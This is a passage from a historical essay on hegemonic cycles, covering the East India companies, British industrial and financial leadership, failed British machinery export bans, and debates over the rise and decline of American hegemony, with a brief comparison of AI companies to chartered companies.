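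The company's success also created enemies at home. It drained money from India, and Arrighi and Silver argue that much of this money fed the growth of British industry. Manufacturers in Birmingham and other provincial towns then campaigned against the company's trading privileges. It lost its monopoly of the Indian trade in 1813 and of the China trade in 1833, when it stopped trading and only governed. The British government took over India in 1858, after the great rebellion of 1857, and the company ceased to exist in 1874.

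Other kinds of firm took over the trade. The family businesses of nineteenth-century Britain had no armies and relied on the British state to protect them around the world. According to Arrighi and his co-authors, the American multinationals that followed depended on their home state even more, but also did more to undermine it, for example by keeping profits in financial markets that no government controlled. The chartered companies, by contrast, had made European states strong enough to no longer need them.

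Governments tried chartered companies again in the late nineteenth century, in Africa and the Pacific. Phillips and Sharman consider them all failures. Arrighi and his co-authors judge the British South Africa Company, which made its money by granting concessions to other firms, more favorably, but they agree that the revival was short. By then European governments could send salaried officials overseas and rule distant territory themselves.

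### Why neither company became independent

The English directors sometimes talked as if their company were a sovereign power. In the mid-1680s they held that the authority of Crown and Parliament stopped at England, Wales and the border town of Berwick. Srivastava went through the records of all 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, and found that after the conquest of Bengal the directors claimed as their own rights the powers they had earlier defended as privileges granted by the Crown. Between 1750 and 1775, they discussed these rights most often in 1773, when Parliament was legislating against them.

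That timing weakens the case that the company wanted independence from Britain. People whose powers are under attack use the strongest legal language they can find, and the directors were still appealing to English law and the good faith of the nation. They wanted Parliament to leave them alone, which is a smaller ambition than independence.

The English company's directors were also in a poor position to break with the British state. The company's legal existence rested on a charter, and although Parliament could not simply cancel it, successive charters took away one privilege after another. The directors met in London three times a week, within easy reach of British courts. They also had little reason to break away, because they had influence in Parliament. Their friends there won them easier terms in 1773, and Burke expected the same connections to get Hastings acquitted.

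The company also needed the Crown's armed forces. Royal and company troops fought together against the French in India between 1756 and 1763, and the French defeat removed the main European obstacle to English conquest. In 1769 the Crown asked in return that its naval commander have a vote on the company's councils in India. The directors refused him a general vote but gave him a share in decisions about war and peace whenever the king's forces took part.

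Debt probably mattered most. It brought about the end of the Dutch company. Parliament had disputed the English company's claim to Bengal since 1767, but won a say in the government only when the company ran out of money. Conquest did not reduce the company's debt, which tripled between 1798 and 1806 while its territory grew enormously.

### Comparisons with AI companies

Several writers have compared today's technology companies with the East India companies. *The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the laboratories building frontier AI models are repeating the English company's progress from trade to government. In its account, a country comes to rely on AI systems that it cannot audit, reproduce or refuse. This lets the laboratory set the norms, and the country eventually loses what the paper calls its cognitive sovereignty. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026)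 finds a similar pattern in private space companies, which gain market power, exploit unclear law and gradually take on some government work in places that states cannot effectively control.

The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) focuses more on the technology giants as instruments of government power, much as the English company was for the Crown, and gives the chipmaker Nvidia as an example. ThePrint raises the opposite concern, that a company could have the power of a nation and answer only to its shareholders. The English company's history supports both descriptions, since it conquered an empire largely for its own benefit and the state then took over that empire.

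Indy Johar, quoted in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Company-State*, notes that most corporations today, unlike the East India Companies, do not govern territory or collect taxes. Their power comes from running systems that governments and populations depend on. Johar also expects no single chartered corporation to replace the old companies, and sees their powers spread over many firms and financial institutions. This fits AI, where several American companies compete to build the best models and none has a chartered monopoly.

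These differences count against the argument of *The Invisible Charter*. The English company traded in India for a century and a half before it governed Bengal, and it made the change with an army and a right to collect taxes. Dependence on its trade had not been enough to give it that power. But without a charter, a government also lacks a means of control, because it cannot refuse to renew a privilege it never granted. Debt would also give a government little control over an AI company rich enough to outgrow the rest of the world economy, as some writers think possible.

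## Britain, from 1815 to the 1870s

Between 1651 and 1802 Britain fought ten wars against other European powers, and it spent most of the next thirteen years fighting Napoleon. It emerged in 1815 with the largest navy in the world, the most extensive European empire since Rome and an economy about halfway through the first industrial revolution. O'Brien (2003), in *The Governance of Globalization*, attributes much of this to taxes. Between 1688 and 1815 British spending on the army and navy rose fifteenfold in real terms, while the economy only tripled. France, Spain and the Netherlands could not match this increase because their methods of tax collection were old and inefficient, and taxpayers resisted every attempt at reform.

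### Cotton, coal and the sea

Britain also had better coal than its rivals. Coal smelted the iron and fed the steam engines, and steam later drove mills, railways and ships. Britain's industrial lead began with cotton. Richard Arkwright's spinning frame let one unskilled worker spin 96 threads at once, while a person at a spinning wheel made one. In 1771 Arkwright opened a mill at Cromford in Derbyshire, where water power drove the machines and the whole process took place under one roof.

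The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 that Britain made about 10 per cent of the world's manufactures in 1830, 20 per cent in 1860 and 23 per cent in 1880. By 1913 its share had fallen to 14 per cent, slightly below Germany's and far below the 32 per cent of the United States. The early figures are rough, since nobody counted the output of Indian or Chinese weavers at the time. But Bairoch's estimates put the British peak around 1880, later than either of Wallerstein's dates for the end of British hegemony, and Britain's share was still growing when its rivals began to gain on it.

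Britain opened its market to foreign goods without asking for anything in return. In the 1840s it repealed the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, and the Navigation Acts. Arrighi (1999) reports in *The Global Market* that Britain bought close to a third of the rest of the world's exports over the next twenty years. Foreigners used the money to buy British manufactures, and London banks financed and settled much of this trade.

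Britain regularly imported more than it exported, and India helped it pay the difference. India sold more to the rest of the world than it bought, but it owed Britain large sums every year, including the cost of its own colonial government, so the money India earned abroad ended up in London. Indian taxpayers also paid for an army that Britain used across Asia and Africa, in 72 campaigns between 1837 and 1900 by one count. The East India Company's conquests thus supported Britain's position long after the company had lost its trade.

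### Laws against diffusion

Parliament tried to keep new industrial techniques in Britain. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists the statutes. An act of 1695 covered stocking-making machinery, and one of 1718 made it an offence to lure skilled workers abroad. Acts of 1774 and 1781 dealt with textile machines and tools, and in the mid-1780s Parliament added the metal trades, glass, pottery, paper and leather. In 1799 it extended the rules on workers to coal miners. According to an official notice in The Gazette, a ship's captain who knowingly carried forbidden tools forfeited £100, and the customs officer who seized them kept half the auction proceeds.

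These laws were based on the assumption that a country could keep a technique secret by watching its ports, but Britain could not keep its workers from leaving. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the rivalry between Britain and France, shows that French recruiters kept hiring key British workers and acquiring British machines throughout the eighteenth century.

Samuel Slater is the best-known emigrant, and American Heritage's *Father Of Our Factory System* tells his story in detail. The son of a Derbyshire farmer, he went to work at fourteen for Jedediah Strutt, Arkwright's partner, and served an apprenticeship in cotton spinning. Before it ended he had become superintendent of one mill and supervised the building of another. He thought he lacked the capital to succeed in England, and he read that Pennsylvania had paid £100 to the designer of a textile machine. In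 September 1789, aged 21, he sailed for New York dressed as a farmer. He took no drawings, and he hid his apprenticeship contract, the only paper that could have given him away.

Americans had been trying to get the Arkwright machines for years. Agents bought them in England, took them apart and shipped the pieces by way of Paris in boxes labelled "glassware", but British officials and the Royal Navy intercepted almost all of the shipments. In Rhode Island, a retired merchant named Moses Brown had bought hand-powered copies of older machines but could not make usable yarn with them. Slater wrote to him in December 1789, offering to run his mill. Brown replied, "We are destitute of a person acquainted with water-frame spinning" (quoted in Housman, *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*).

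When Slater saw Brown's machines in January 1790, he refused to use them. He drew new ones from memory in chalk on wood, including the different speeds at which the parts had to turn, and local craftsmen cut the timber, forged the shafts and set the teeth. At the first trial, the raw cotton piled up on the carding machine, which was supposed to comb the fibres straight. Slater eventually worked out that the metal teeth were too far apart and bent under the load, and he and their maker beat them into shape with a piece of grindstone. The mill at Pawtucket spun its first yarn on 20 December 1790. Slater sent a sample to Strutt, who called it excellent.

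The lag from Cromford to Pawtucket was nineteen years, but Slater needed less than sixteen months of that, from leaving home to spinning yarn. For the rest of the time Americans had money, water power and competent ironworkers, but nobody who knew the whole process and was willing to move. The law probably helped to keep such people in England, but it could not recover the knowledge of anyone who left.

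One working mill was also not yet an industry. The mill began with four workers and had nine after a month. The earliest were children of seven to twelve, according to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*. Customers preferred English yarn at first, and within four months Brown proposed petitioning Congress for higher duties on imported cotton goods. Less than two years later the mill was making more yarn than the local weavers could use, and Brown complained that Slater would "spin all my farms into cotton yarn". Former employees left to start their own mills. American Heritage counts 165 in Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Connecticut by the end of the War of 1812, while Housman gives 167 by 1815 for Rhode Island alone. These counts conflict, but by either one the Americans took more than forty years from the opening of Cromford to build a substantial cotton industry.

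The British laws can explain only part of that delay. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy's study of the Philadelphia region, finds that the timing depended on market forces and technical constraints as well as on efforts to help or hinder the transfer.

### Chaff cutters and Belgian machines

In 1824 the radical member of Parliament Joseph Hume moved for an inquiry into the laws on artisans and machinery, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from that year but kept the ban on exporting many machines, though the Board of Trade could make exceptions case by case.

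Britain enforced its restrictions on machinery exports poorly. Customs officers told an inquiry that they had great difficulty telling forbidden machinery from permitted, according to Hansard for February 1825. Smugglers sent machines out in pieces, and a seized piece was worthless without the rest, so the owner could buy it back for almost nothing and ship it again. In 1841 Mark Philips, a Manchester MP, read smuggling rates to the Commons from a pamphlet by machine-makers, as Hansard records. Smuggling cost 40 to 50 per cent of the value of a bulky machine, 10 to 25 per cent for a small one, and 25 per cent on average for all the machinery of a cotton mill. One man had exported 500 spiral cutters, a part for finishing woollen cloth, as "chaff cutters", and boasted about it. Another was refused a licence and replied that the machine would leave England within 24 hours anyway.

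The machine-makers wanted the ban repealed, so they had good reason to make it look absurd. The customs service had no such motive, yet one of its officials said in 1824 and again in 1841 that the law did not work. Jeremy, who studied the Board of Trade's records, also concludes that the policy became increasingly hard to enforce.

The ban also failed to cover machine tools, the machines that make other machines. According to Philips, exporters shipped enough of them each year to equip eight or ten of the largest engineering works in Britain. By 1841 continental firms using such tools could sell cotton machinery for less than smuggled English machinery.

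William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, moved the repeal in August 1843. According to Hansard, he said that foreigners had made scarcely any machinery in 1825, and that Belgium had exported £69,000 worth in 1834 and £236,000 worth in 1838, although 1838 was an exceptional year. Those dates put the lag in machine-making at about nine years, half the American lag in spinning. However, Gladstone exaggerated the starting point, because the English mechanic William Cockerill had been building spinning machines in what became Belgium since about 1800. The nine years are better read as the time a small trade, largely founded by British emigrants, took to become an exporting industry. The Belgians had not caught up on cost either, since a machine of English quality still cost 20 to 30 per cent more abroad.

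Gladstone also worked out how little the ban still achieved. A foreign mill-owner who could legally buy an English machine would save only 5 to 10 per cent of its price, after paying 10 per cent for carriage and 10 to 15 per cent in import duty. Machinery accounted for at most 5 per cent of the value of the cloth, so repeal would make foreign cloth cheaper by between a quarter and a half of one per cent. Meanwhile, the ban was losing Britain orders. Three days earlier, an Italian buyer had told Gladstone that he had just placed his orders in Belgium because of the British law. Manufacturers in Zurich had stopped making cotton machinery when Britain relaxed the rules for it, and said they would buy flax machinery from Leeds too if they could import it without risk.

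Parliament repealed the ban that year. Critics of American controls on AI chips now make the same complaint, that a ban creates the foreign suppliers it was meant to prevent. The British ban was less likely to work, though. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post that discusses Jeremy's article with the chip controls in mind, points out that British customs officers were far less able to catch offenders than American officials are now, and that a spinning jenny was far easier to copy than equipment with thousands of specialised parts.

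### Losing industry, keeping the bank

From 1873 to 1896 prices fell almost everywhere. Arrighi traces this to the railways and steamships of the previous decades, which brought cheap grain from newly opened continents to Europe and ruined many of its farmers. Labour and capital moved from farming to industry, and governments put up tariffs to protect the new factories. Continental states were also building railways for military reasons, and the demand for rails and engines did more than anything else to narrow the industrial gap with Britain.

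Germany's growth alarmed the British most because Germany was close and could threaten them at sea. The United States grew faster. After the Civil War it built railways across the continent, mostly with British money, and it had abundant land and minerals, a huge domestic market and a steady supply of European immigrants, many of them skilled. O'Brien writes that American output passed that of Britain, France and Germany combined shortly after the war. That must be far too early, since on Bairoch's estimates Britain alone still made half as much again as the United States in manufactures in 1880. By 1900 the Americans were well ahead. Tobias Sytsma, in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, treats this as the normal case, in which the underlying forces favour catching up whatever the leader does. (The political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on how widely a country spreads new techniques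 through its economy.)

London's finance did best in these years. As more countries industrialised and traded, they needed one place to settle their payments, and the British had the most capital to lend. Arrighi quotes the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who wrote that if London was ever the real economic hub of the world, it was between 1870 and 1913. London ran this system on little gold. In 1910 the United States held 31 per cent of the world's official gold reserves, and the Bank of England held less than 15 per cent as much. This caused no trouble while Americans were heavily in debt to Britain, because those debts gave Britain a claim on American gold.

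The navy kept its lead differently, without depending on better ships. British policy was to match the combined fleets of any two rivals. From the middle of the century the French launched a series of improved armoured steamships, and each time Britain responded by building more. This was expensive, but it worked until Germany, which had a larger industrial base than France, joined the race. After 1902 Britain had to bring its fleet home to the North Sea, which left the empire thinly guarded. It still had the largest navy in 1914, but in 1922 it agreed by treaty to parity with the United States in battleships.

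Britain kept its financial and naval lead for a generation after other countries had caught up in manufacturing. Wallerstein's sequence predicts this order of decline, and it fits Britain much better than it fits the Dutch.

### Debts instead of a war

The First World War ended the arrangement with American debtors. From 1914 Britain borrowed for itself and guaranteed loans to Russia, Italy and France, as it had financed coalitions against Napoleon. This time the arms and food came from the United States, which wanted little from Britain in return. Britain shipped gold and sold its American investments, and when these did not cover the bill, it borrowed in New York and Chicago. Its credit was nearly exhausted when the United States joined the war in 1917. By then Americans had bought back most of what they owed, and the Bank of England had lost its claim on their gold.

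The United States could now have taken over, but for about twenty years it mostly declined to. It insisted that its allies repay their war loans in full, while Congress raised tariffs on the goods they might have sold to earn the money. American banks lent abroad almost twice as much as British banks between 1924 and 1929, but erratically. Their lending fell from over $1 billion in 1927 to $700 million in 1928, as the boom on Wall Street drew money home, and in 1929 more came back than went out. In May 1931 a large Viennese bank, the Credit-Anstalt, failed. The panic spread to Germany and then to London, and on 21 September Britain gave up the gold standard, the promise to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold. Twenty-one other countries followed.

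The United States already accounted for over 40 per cent of world production in the 1920s, so for more than a decade the strongest economy and the centre of world finance were in different countries. That changed only with the Second World War. In 1944, at Bretton Woods, the Allies agreed on a monetary system built around the dollar. By the end of the war Britain was among the countries asking the United States for aid.

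Britain lost its lead to the United States without a war between them. Wallerstein's scheme does not need one, since both fought Germany, but rivals of this size have often fought. O'Brien stresses that Britain repeatedly gave way to the United States in nineteenth-century disputes, including those over Texas, Oregon, Venezuela and Panama. The Royal Navy also kept other European powers out of the Americas, which protected the country that would replace Britain. The Disorder of Things' *The Anglosphere, Part Two* calls the result a "pacted transition" and follows the political scientist Charles Kupchan, who argues that British concessions opened the way and that talk of a shared "Anglo-Saxon race" then made the friendship last. If that is right, the peace between the two countries during the handover depended on a sense of kinship that few rivals have, and on a third power that both feared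 more.

### Was Britain a hegemon at all?

O'Brien thinks the succession from Britain to the United States is "virtually a myth". In his view, Britain had primacy, meaning it ranked first among the great powers, but it never made or enforced the rules for the others. Even in 1815, the peacemakers wanted to restore a balance of power that would, among other things, keep Britain in check, and they did not look to Britain to lead them.

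Much of his case concerns money. After 1815 British voters and taxpayers were tired of war finance. Governments had to balance their budgets, keep the pound tied to gold and hold taxes down, so they could not pay for both a large army in Europe and an expanding empire. They avoided sending troops to the continent, apart from the Crimean War of 1854–56. The Bank of England was a private company and took no responsibility for the world's monetary system. The United States after 1941, by contrast, kept garrisons around the world and could run deficits for decades because foreigners were willing to hold dollars.

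Free trade looks like the best evidence of British leadership, and O'Brien partly accepts it, though ministers repealed the Corn Laws to settle a domestic quarrel between landowners and other interests. Other governments followed for about thirty years, often because they wanted cheaper food and more revenue. When they returned to tariffs after 1870, Britain called no conference and refused to threaten retaliation, relying unsuccessfully on its own good example.

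Arrighi defines hegemony by the consent of other governments, so a state can qualify without intending to lead or having an army on the continent. By this standard, much of O'Brien's evidence supports calling Britain a hegemon. After 1815 Britain handed back some of the Dutch and French colonies it had taken, supported France's return as a great power, protected shipping and charted the oceans for everyone's use. Governments that had spent centuries trying to be self-sufficient came to depend on the British market because it was profitable. But Arrighi limits the claim to the West, since Britain ruled largely by coercion in Asia and Africa.

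The reply works against the argument from intentions, since a government can lead without planning to, but it works less well against the argument from tariffs. If governments lowered tariffs for their own reasons and raised them again as soon as their interests changed, it is hard to tell how much they were following Britain and how much they were agreeing with it for a while. Arrighi's test depends on what those governments believed, which is much harder to establish than how much cotton they bought. Even so, both accounts place the height of British influence over other governments between the 1840s and the early 1870s. That is about thirty years, close to the shorter of Wallerstein's estimates.

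## The United States, from 1945 to the 1970s and after

The Second World War bankrupted Britain and enriched the United States. According to Angus Maddison's estimates, which Boswell draws on, the American share of world output reached 35 per cent during the war. Paul Bairoch's series puts the American share of world manufacturing at about 45 per cent in 1953, up from 31 per cent in 1938. In the late 1940s the American government held roughly two-thirds of the world's official gold. The US Navy had a near-monopoly on sea power with global reach, and no other country had the atomic bomb until 1949.

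Part of this lead was temporary, because bombing and occupation had ruined industry in Germany, Japan and much of the rest of Europe. The American share was going to fall when those countries rebuilt, however well American firms performed. Much of the argument about American decline is about whether the share fell further than those countries' recovery explains.

### Protection at a low price

Franklin Roosevelt wanted to organize the postwar peace through the United Nations. Arrighi describes the plan as a New Deal for the whole world, in which the United States would use its money to draw poor countries, and even the Soviet Union, into one system, much as welfare spending had calmed unrest at home. Congress and American business thought this too expensive. Harry Truman settled for a smaller plan, an alliance against the Soviet Union that rested on American control of world money and of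 most military power. Even that was hard to fund until the Korean War began in 1950.

Under the Bretton Woods agreement, other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. American military aid and spending abroad then supplied the dollars other countries needed for trade. World trade and production grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than ever before.

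To explain why other governments accepted the arrangement, Arrighi uses the sociologist Charles Tilly's distinction between legitimate protection and a racket. A legitimate protector cheaply shields others from a danger it did not create, while a racketeer creates the danger and then charges for protection from it. By this test the United States began as a legitimate protector. Both world wars had started in Europe, and no other state could offer protection nearly as cheaply, because surplus American capital paid for it.

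Gowan finds that the American position was much stronger than the British one had been. Britain had relied on its own example, but the United States could impose rules on the other rich countries and exempt itself when the rules became inconvenient.

### Why the peak ended

By the late 1960s German and Japanese firms were underselling American ones in the United States, so the country no longer passed Wallerstein's economic test. In 1971 the United States imported more goods than it exported for the first time since the nineteenth century. Wallerstein dates the end of American hegemony to 1967–73.

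The Vietnam War weakened the United States in other ways. In both world wars, Arrighi points out, the United States let other countries do most of the fighting, sold them food and weapons, and joined late. In Vietnam it did most of the fighting itself, while its European and East Asian clients built up their industries. Meanwhile, American multinationals kept their profits in financial markets abroad, where the government could not tax them. The war also made American protection look less reliable than its clients had supposed.

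The United States had to pay for all this in dollars, and foreign governments could exchange those dollars for gold. The American gold stock fell from about $24 billion in 1949 to about $10 billion in August 1971, when Richard Nixon ended the exchange. By 1973 the main currencies were floating against one another.

Arrighi calls the point at which a leading power turns from production to finance its "signal crisis". According to Pereira and Sardo's *The Systemic Cycles of Accumulation in the Work of Giovanni Arrighi* (2022), his main work, *The Long Twentieth Century* (1994), dates the American signal crisis to 1973. In Arrighi's theory, two decades of high profits caused the crisis by leaving owners with more capital than they could profitably invest in production.

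The manufacturing figures fit these dates badly. On Bairoch's estimates, the American share of world manufacturing had already fallen from 45 per cent to 35 per cent by 1963, when American hegemony was at its peak. It then slipped only to 33 per cent by 1973, one point above its 1913 level. The earlier, larger drop looks like the result of other countries recovering from the war. The case that American hegemony ended around 1970 has to rest on the trade balance, Vietnam and the dollar.

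### Finance as symptom or weapon

Leading powers in decline have usually enjoyed a late recovery by lending to everyone else, and Arrighi sees the Reagan and Clinton years as an example. He thinks the United States also began to turn its protection into a racket. The Reagan administration pressed Japan, the client most dependent on American protection, to limit its exports and use its surplus capital to finance American deficits. For the 1991 war against Iraq, Washington collected $54.1 billion from its allies, including $13 billion from Japan, and paid only $7 billion itself. When it asked for help with the occupation of Iraq in 2003, donors gave less than an eighth of the $36 billion target in grants, and Japan pledged $1.5 billion. Arrighi concluded in 2005 that clients no longer valued American protection enough to pay for it, and that the United States had failed in its attempt to become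 the centre of a world state.

Gowan draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same decades. He argues that the American government started the turn to finance as much as American capitalists did, and used finance to fight back against competitors. Once the dollar no longer had to be exchanged for gold, Washington could raise or lower the currency's value to suit itself. It put monetary pressure on France in the early 1980s to defeat a programme of government-led growth, and used the exchange rate with the yen to make Japan open its financial markets. Money flowing into New York also helped pay for Reagan's military build-up.

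Gowan has the stronger argument on one point. In the Dutch and British cases, the declining leader lent to its successor and stopped being a creditor only when war came. The United States became a large debtor in peacetime, in the 1980s, and borrowed heavily from the country that seemed likely to replace it. This departure from the earlier pattern could mean that the United States depended on its rivals' savings, or that it had become powerful enough to make them lend.

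### The quarrel over decline

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, had attacked the idea of American decline in her 1987 article *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony*. She argued that shares of output and exports did not measure structural power, her term for the ability to shape the arrangements in security, production, finance and knowledge within which other countries have to operate. National statistics count a factory in Germany as German even if Americans own and direct it. In her view, American governments had caused the monetary disorder of the time by misusing their power, which was still great. Arrighi's point about untaxed profits is a partial answer to her argument, because Washington could not necessarily use the output that American managers directed abroad.

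Gowan's case that American political power might break the cycle went further. Christopher Chase-Dunn, a leading member of Wallerstein's school, had defined a world-empire as a state large enough to stop the balance of power from working. Gowan argued that the United States had already done this. It decided how safe Germany and Japan were from their nuclear neighbours, and it controlled the sea routes that brought their oil. It could therefore get them to want what it wanted without giving many orders.

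Chase-Dunn had also argued that an empire would have to stop its military technology from spreading, which he thought impossible. Gowan considered this requirement too strict, because an empire needs only a decisive lead at any given time, which depends on its military research spending relative to its rivals as well as on secrecy. So the spread of technology need not by itself bring a leader down. But Gowan doubted that the United States could keep its lead in industry. Its boom in the 1990s had relied on share speculation and debt, the gains from information technology were uncertain, and Germany and Japan could still use their own laws to restrict American firms.

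Boswell replied that Gowan had offered no measurements, and supplied some. The American share of sea power with global reach fell from a near-monopoly after the war to about 60 per cent in the 1970s, and was the same in 2000. By then the United States had no military competitor, because the Soviet Union had collapsed. But its share of world output had fallen from 35 per cent during the war to about 22 per cent in 1998. Boswell concluded that the United States still had military leadership but was losing its hegemony, and that its weapons had become partly a burden, since other rich countries benefited from the order those weapons provided without paying for it.

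Boswell also argued that what Gowan called an empire was hegemony. Wallerstein's school had always used that word for leadership that other states follow because their security and their banks depend on it. An empire openly controls other governments, and in 2003 the United States had too little control over Europe to make France and Germany support it in Iraq.

Boswell's comparison of British and American shares of world output is less convincing. Maddison's data give Britain only 5 per cent of world output in 1820 and 9 per cent in 1870, far below the American figures, which supports Gowan's view that the United States was a different kind of hegemon. Boswell raises the British share to 21 per cent in both years by adding India, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. Most of the increase must come from India, and it mainly reflects the size of India's population. Indian taxes and soldiers did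 help Britain, but Indian farm output is poor evidence that British producers were more efficient than others.

The two sides agreed about many of the facts but disagreed about which kind of power matters most. The United States lost its hegemony around 1970 if what matters most is the power to outproduce everyone, but it lost it much later, or still has it, if what matters most is the power to set the terms on which others produce.

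### Arrighi's forecasts

In 1994 Arrighi expected the centre of capital accumulation to move to East Asia, probably led by Japan. Like every earlier successor, Japan had surplus capital, but it lacked the military power to match. Earlier leaders had either had both or, like the Genoese, worked with a state that fought for them. Now military power was concentrated in the United States and surplus capital in East Asia, and Arrighi ended his book with three possible outcomes.

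In one of Arrighi's scenarios, the United States and its European allies use their military superiority to take control of East Asia's surplus capital, by force, cunning or persuasion. This ends the succession of leaders and creates the first truly global world-empire. In another, East Asian capital takes over the leading role without the military power that had always gone with it. Arrighi agreed with Braudel that "Capitalism only triumphs when it becomes identified with the state", so he thought capitalism might then wither and leave a world of markets with no dominant power above them. He also thought the violence released by the end of the Cold War order might keep growing and return the world to lasting chaos, or destroy humanity.

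A forecast that allows for empire, a market society and the end of the world is difficult to refute, but the narrower prediction about Japan was testable, and it failed. Japanese share and land prices had collapsed before the book appeared, and the economy stagnated for much of the next two decades. Andreas recalls in *Changing Colours in China* how hopeful Arrighi had been about Japan's economic rise without military power.

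By 2005 Arrighi was writing about China instead. He compared it to the United States in the world wars, growing rich while others fought, and called it the real winner of the war on terrorism. According to the historian Vanhaute, Arrighi's last book, *Adam Smith in Beijing* (2007), argues that a world-market society centred on East Asia had become more likely. Arrighi's earlier forecast was therefore right about the region, though not the country. It was still better than Wallerstein's guess of Japan or western Europe, and than Boswell's 2004 claim that only the European Union could contend for hegemony in the next twenty to thirty years.

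The table compares Boswell's shares of world output for 1999, which come from the US Department of Energy, with shares calculated from World Bank figures for 2024. Both use market exchange rates. Because the sources differ, small changes mean little. The European Union had 15 members in 1999 and has 27 now, without Britain.

| | Share of world output, 1999 | Share of world output, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
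| United States | 28% | about 26% |
| European Union | 30% | 17–18% |
| Japan | 12% | under 4% |
| China | 4% | about 17% |

The American share of world output has barely moved in 25 years, though Wallerstein's school counts the whole period as one of decline. China's growing share has come mostly out of Japan's and Europe's. The United States does worse on other measures. Adjusted for price differences, Chinese output passed American output during the 2010s, and China now makes more than a quarter of the world's manufactures by value, while the United States makes about a sixth.

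American military and financial power have lasted longer. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the United States spent $997 billion on its armed forces in 2024, 37 per cent of the world total and about three times the estimate for China. According to the International Monetary Fund, the dollar's share of central banks' foreign currency reserves fell from over 70 per cent around 2000 to about 58 per cent at the end of 2024. The euro, which Boswell saw as the dollar's first real competitor, has about 20 per cent, roughly its share when it began, and the Chinese yuan has about 2 per cent.

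These figures broadly fit Wallerstein's order of decline, in which production goes first and finance last. They fit Arrighi's later picture less well. In 1994 he had in mind an East Asia that was rich in money but unarmed, whereas China now has the world's second-largest military budget. The American state has also not gained control of Chinese savings.

### Has the terminal crisis come?

In 2005 Arrighi wrote that the "terminal crisis" of American hegemony was under way, but he died in 2009 without settling when the American cycle would end. Pereira and Sardo suggest that it ended with the financial crisis of 2008, and that a new cycle then began under the United States and China together.

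Neither half of this is very persuasive. In Arrighi's earlier cycles, the terminal crisis destroyed the old leader's position in world finance. But in 2008 frightened investors around the world bought dollars, and foreign central banks borrowed them from the Federal Reserve. As for the joint cycle, Pereira and Sardo themselves argue that Spain and Genoa could not share hegemony, because two states will not always want the same foreign policy. If so, a cycle led jointly by the United States and China would have no hegemon.

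Their dates show how long the gap between signal crisis and terminal crisis can be. It lasted 91 years in the Genoese cycle (1557 to 1648), 36 in the Dutch (1748 to 1784), and about 59 in the British, if one counts from 1870, when they start the American cycle, to 1929. By 2026, 53 years had passed since 1973, which is within this range, so the absence of a clear collapse does not refute Arrighi. But the intervals vary so much that a terminal crisis at almost any time in the next few decades would be consistent with the theory.

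The economist DeLong, in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, dates the end of American hegemony much later. DeLong distinguishes geostrategic, political, economic and cultural hegemony, and thinks the United States had all four from 1945 to 2020, with cracks in the 1970s and again under George W. Bush. In this account, the United States threw its position away, rather than losing it to a rival, by neglecting its alliances, damaging its own science and driving off talented immigrants, above all under Donald Trump. DeLong expects a balance of power to follow, because China's leaders show little sign of wanting the burden of running a world order, which the United States also did not want in 1920.

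DeLong's evidence is mostly about the conduct of one president, and it is too early to tell how much of the damage will last. DeLong gives American hegemony 75 years, about three times as long as Wallerstein does. DeLong also thinks Britain became hegemonic only after 1870, about when Wallerstein thinks its hegemony ended. Both writers know the same events, so they must disagree about what a hegemon does, which is a reason for caution in using either's dates.

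DeLong makes a similar point about the political scientist Robert Keohane, whose *After Hegemony* (1984) asked how international cooperation could survive the loss of American dominance. In DeLong's view, American power was rising again as Keohane wrote, and did not fall back to its 1970s level until 2016. People who believed they were living through a decline have been poor judges of how far it had gone.

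### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In the 1980s many officials in Washington feared that Japan would overtake the United States by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). The fear rested on a common theory of how technology makes a country powerful. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, writes that a great power has become a hegemon "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Leading sectors are new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton in the 1780s. In this theory, the first country to develop such an industry earns monopoly profits and turns them into power.

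Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that this gets the mechanism wrong. He looks at general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in many industries and work best alongside other inventions. Ding told EIG (2024), an American think tank, that "the big three" are the steam engine, electricity and the computer, one from each of the three industrial revolutions. In his account, long-run growth depends on how widely a country's firms adopt such a technology, and leadership passes to the country that adopts it most widely, even if others invented it.

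Ding calls this process diffusion, and he told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels research centre, that he means the spread of a technology across a population of users. Historians who write about Slater or Colbert's spies use the same word for the leak of a technology to a rival country. A technology can leak to a rival at a very different speed from its spread among users, as with Slater's first mill and the growth of an American cotton industry.

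In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding plays down cotton's role in the first industrial revolution. He argues that Britain pulled ahead of the Netherlands and France because iron, machine-making and mechanisation spread gradually through its whole economy, and because it was better at adopting them on a large scale. In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, both Germany and the United States overtook Britain. Germany dominated chemicals, the sort of science-based industry that the older theory favours, but the United States gained most in productivity. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms used in one industry after another, and to a broad supply of ordinary mechanical engineers who knew how to install them.

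Japan is the test case for the third industrial revolution. Its firms won large shares of the world market in electronics and memory chips, as worried officials had predicted in the 1980s, but Japan never overtook the United States in productivity. Ding argues that this was because American offices, shops and factories adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained far more software engineers to help them.

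Of these three cases, Japan's provides the main evidence for choosing between the two theories. In the first industrial revolution, Britain led in cotton and also in the spread of machinery, so both theories predict the same winner. In the second, the United States was strong in new industries as well as in spreading techniques. The theories clearly disagree only in the third, where Ding's fits better. But this is a single case, and it has other possible explanations. Japan's financial bubble burst in 1990 and its population was ageing. Gowan would add that Washington used the exchange rate and trade agreements to hold Japan back, and would attribute the outcome to political power.

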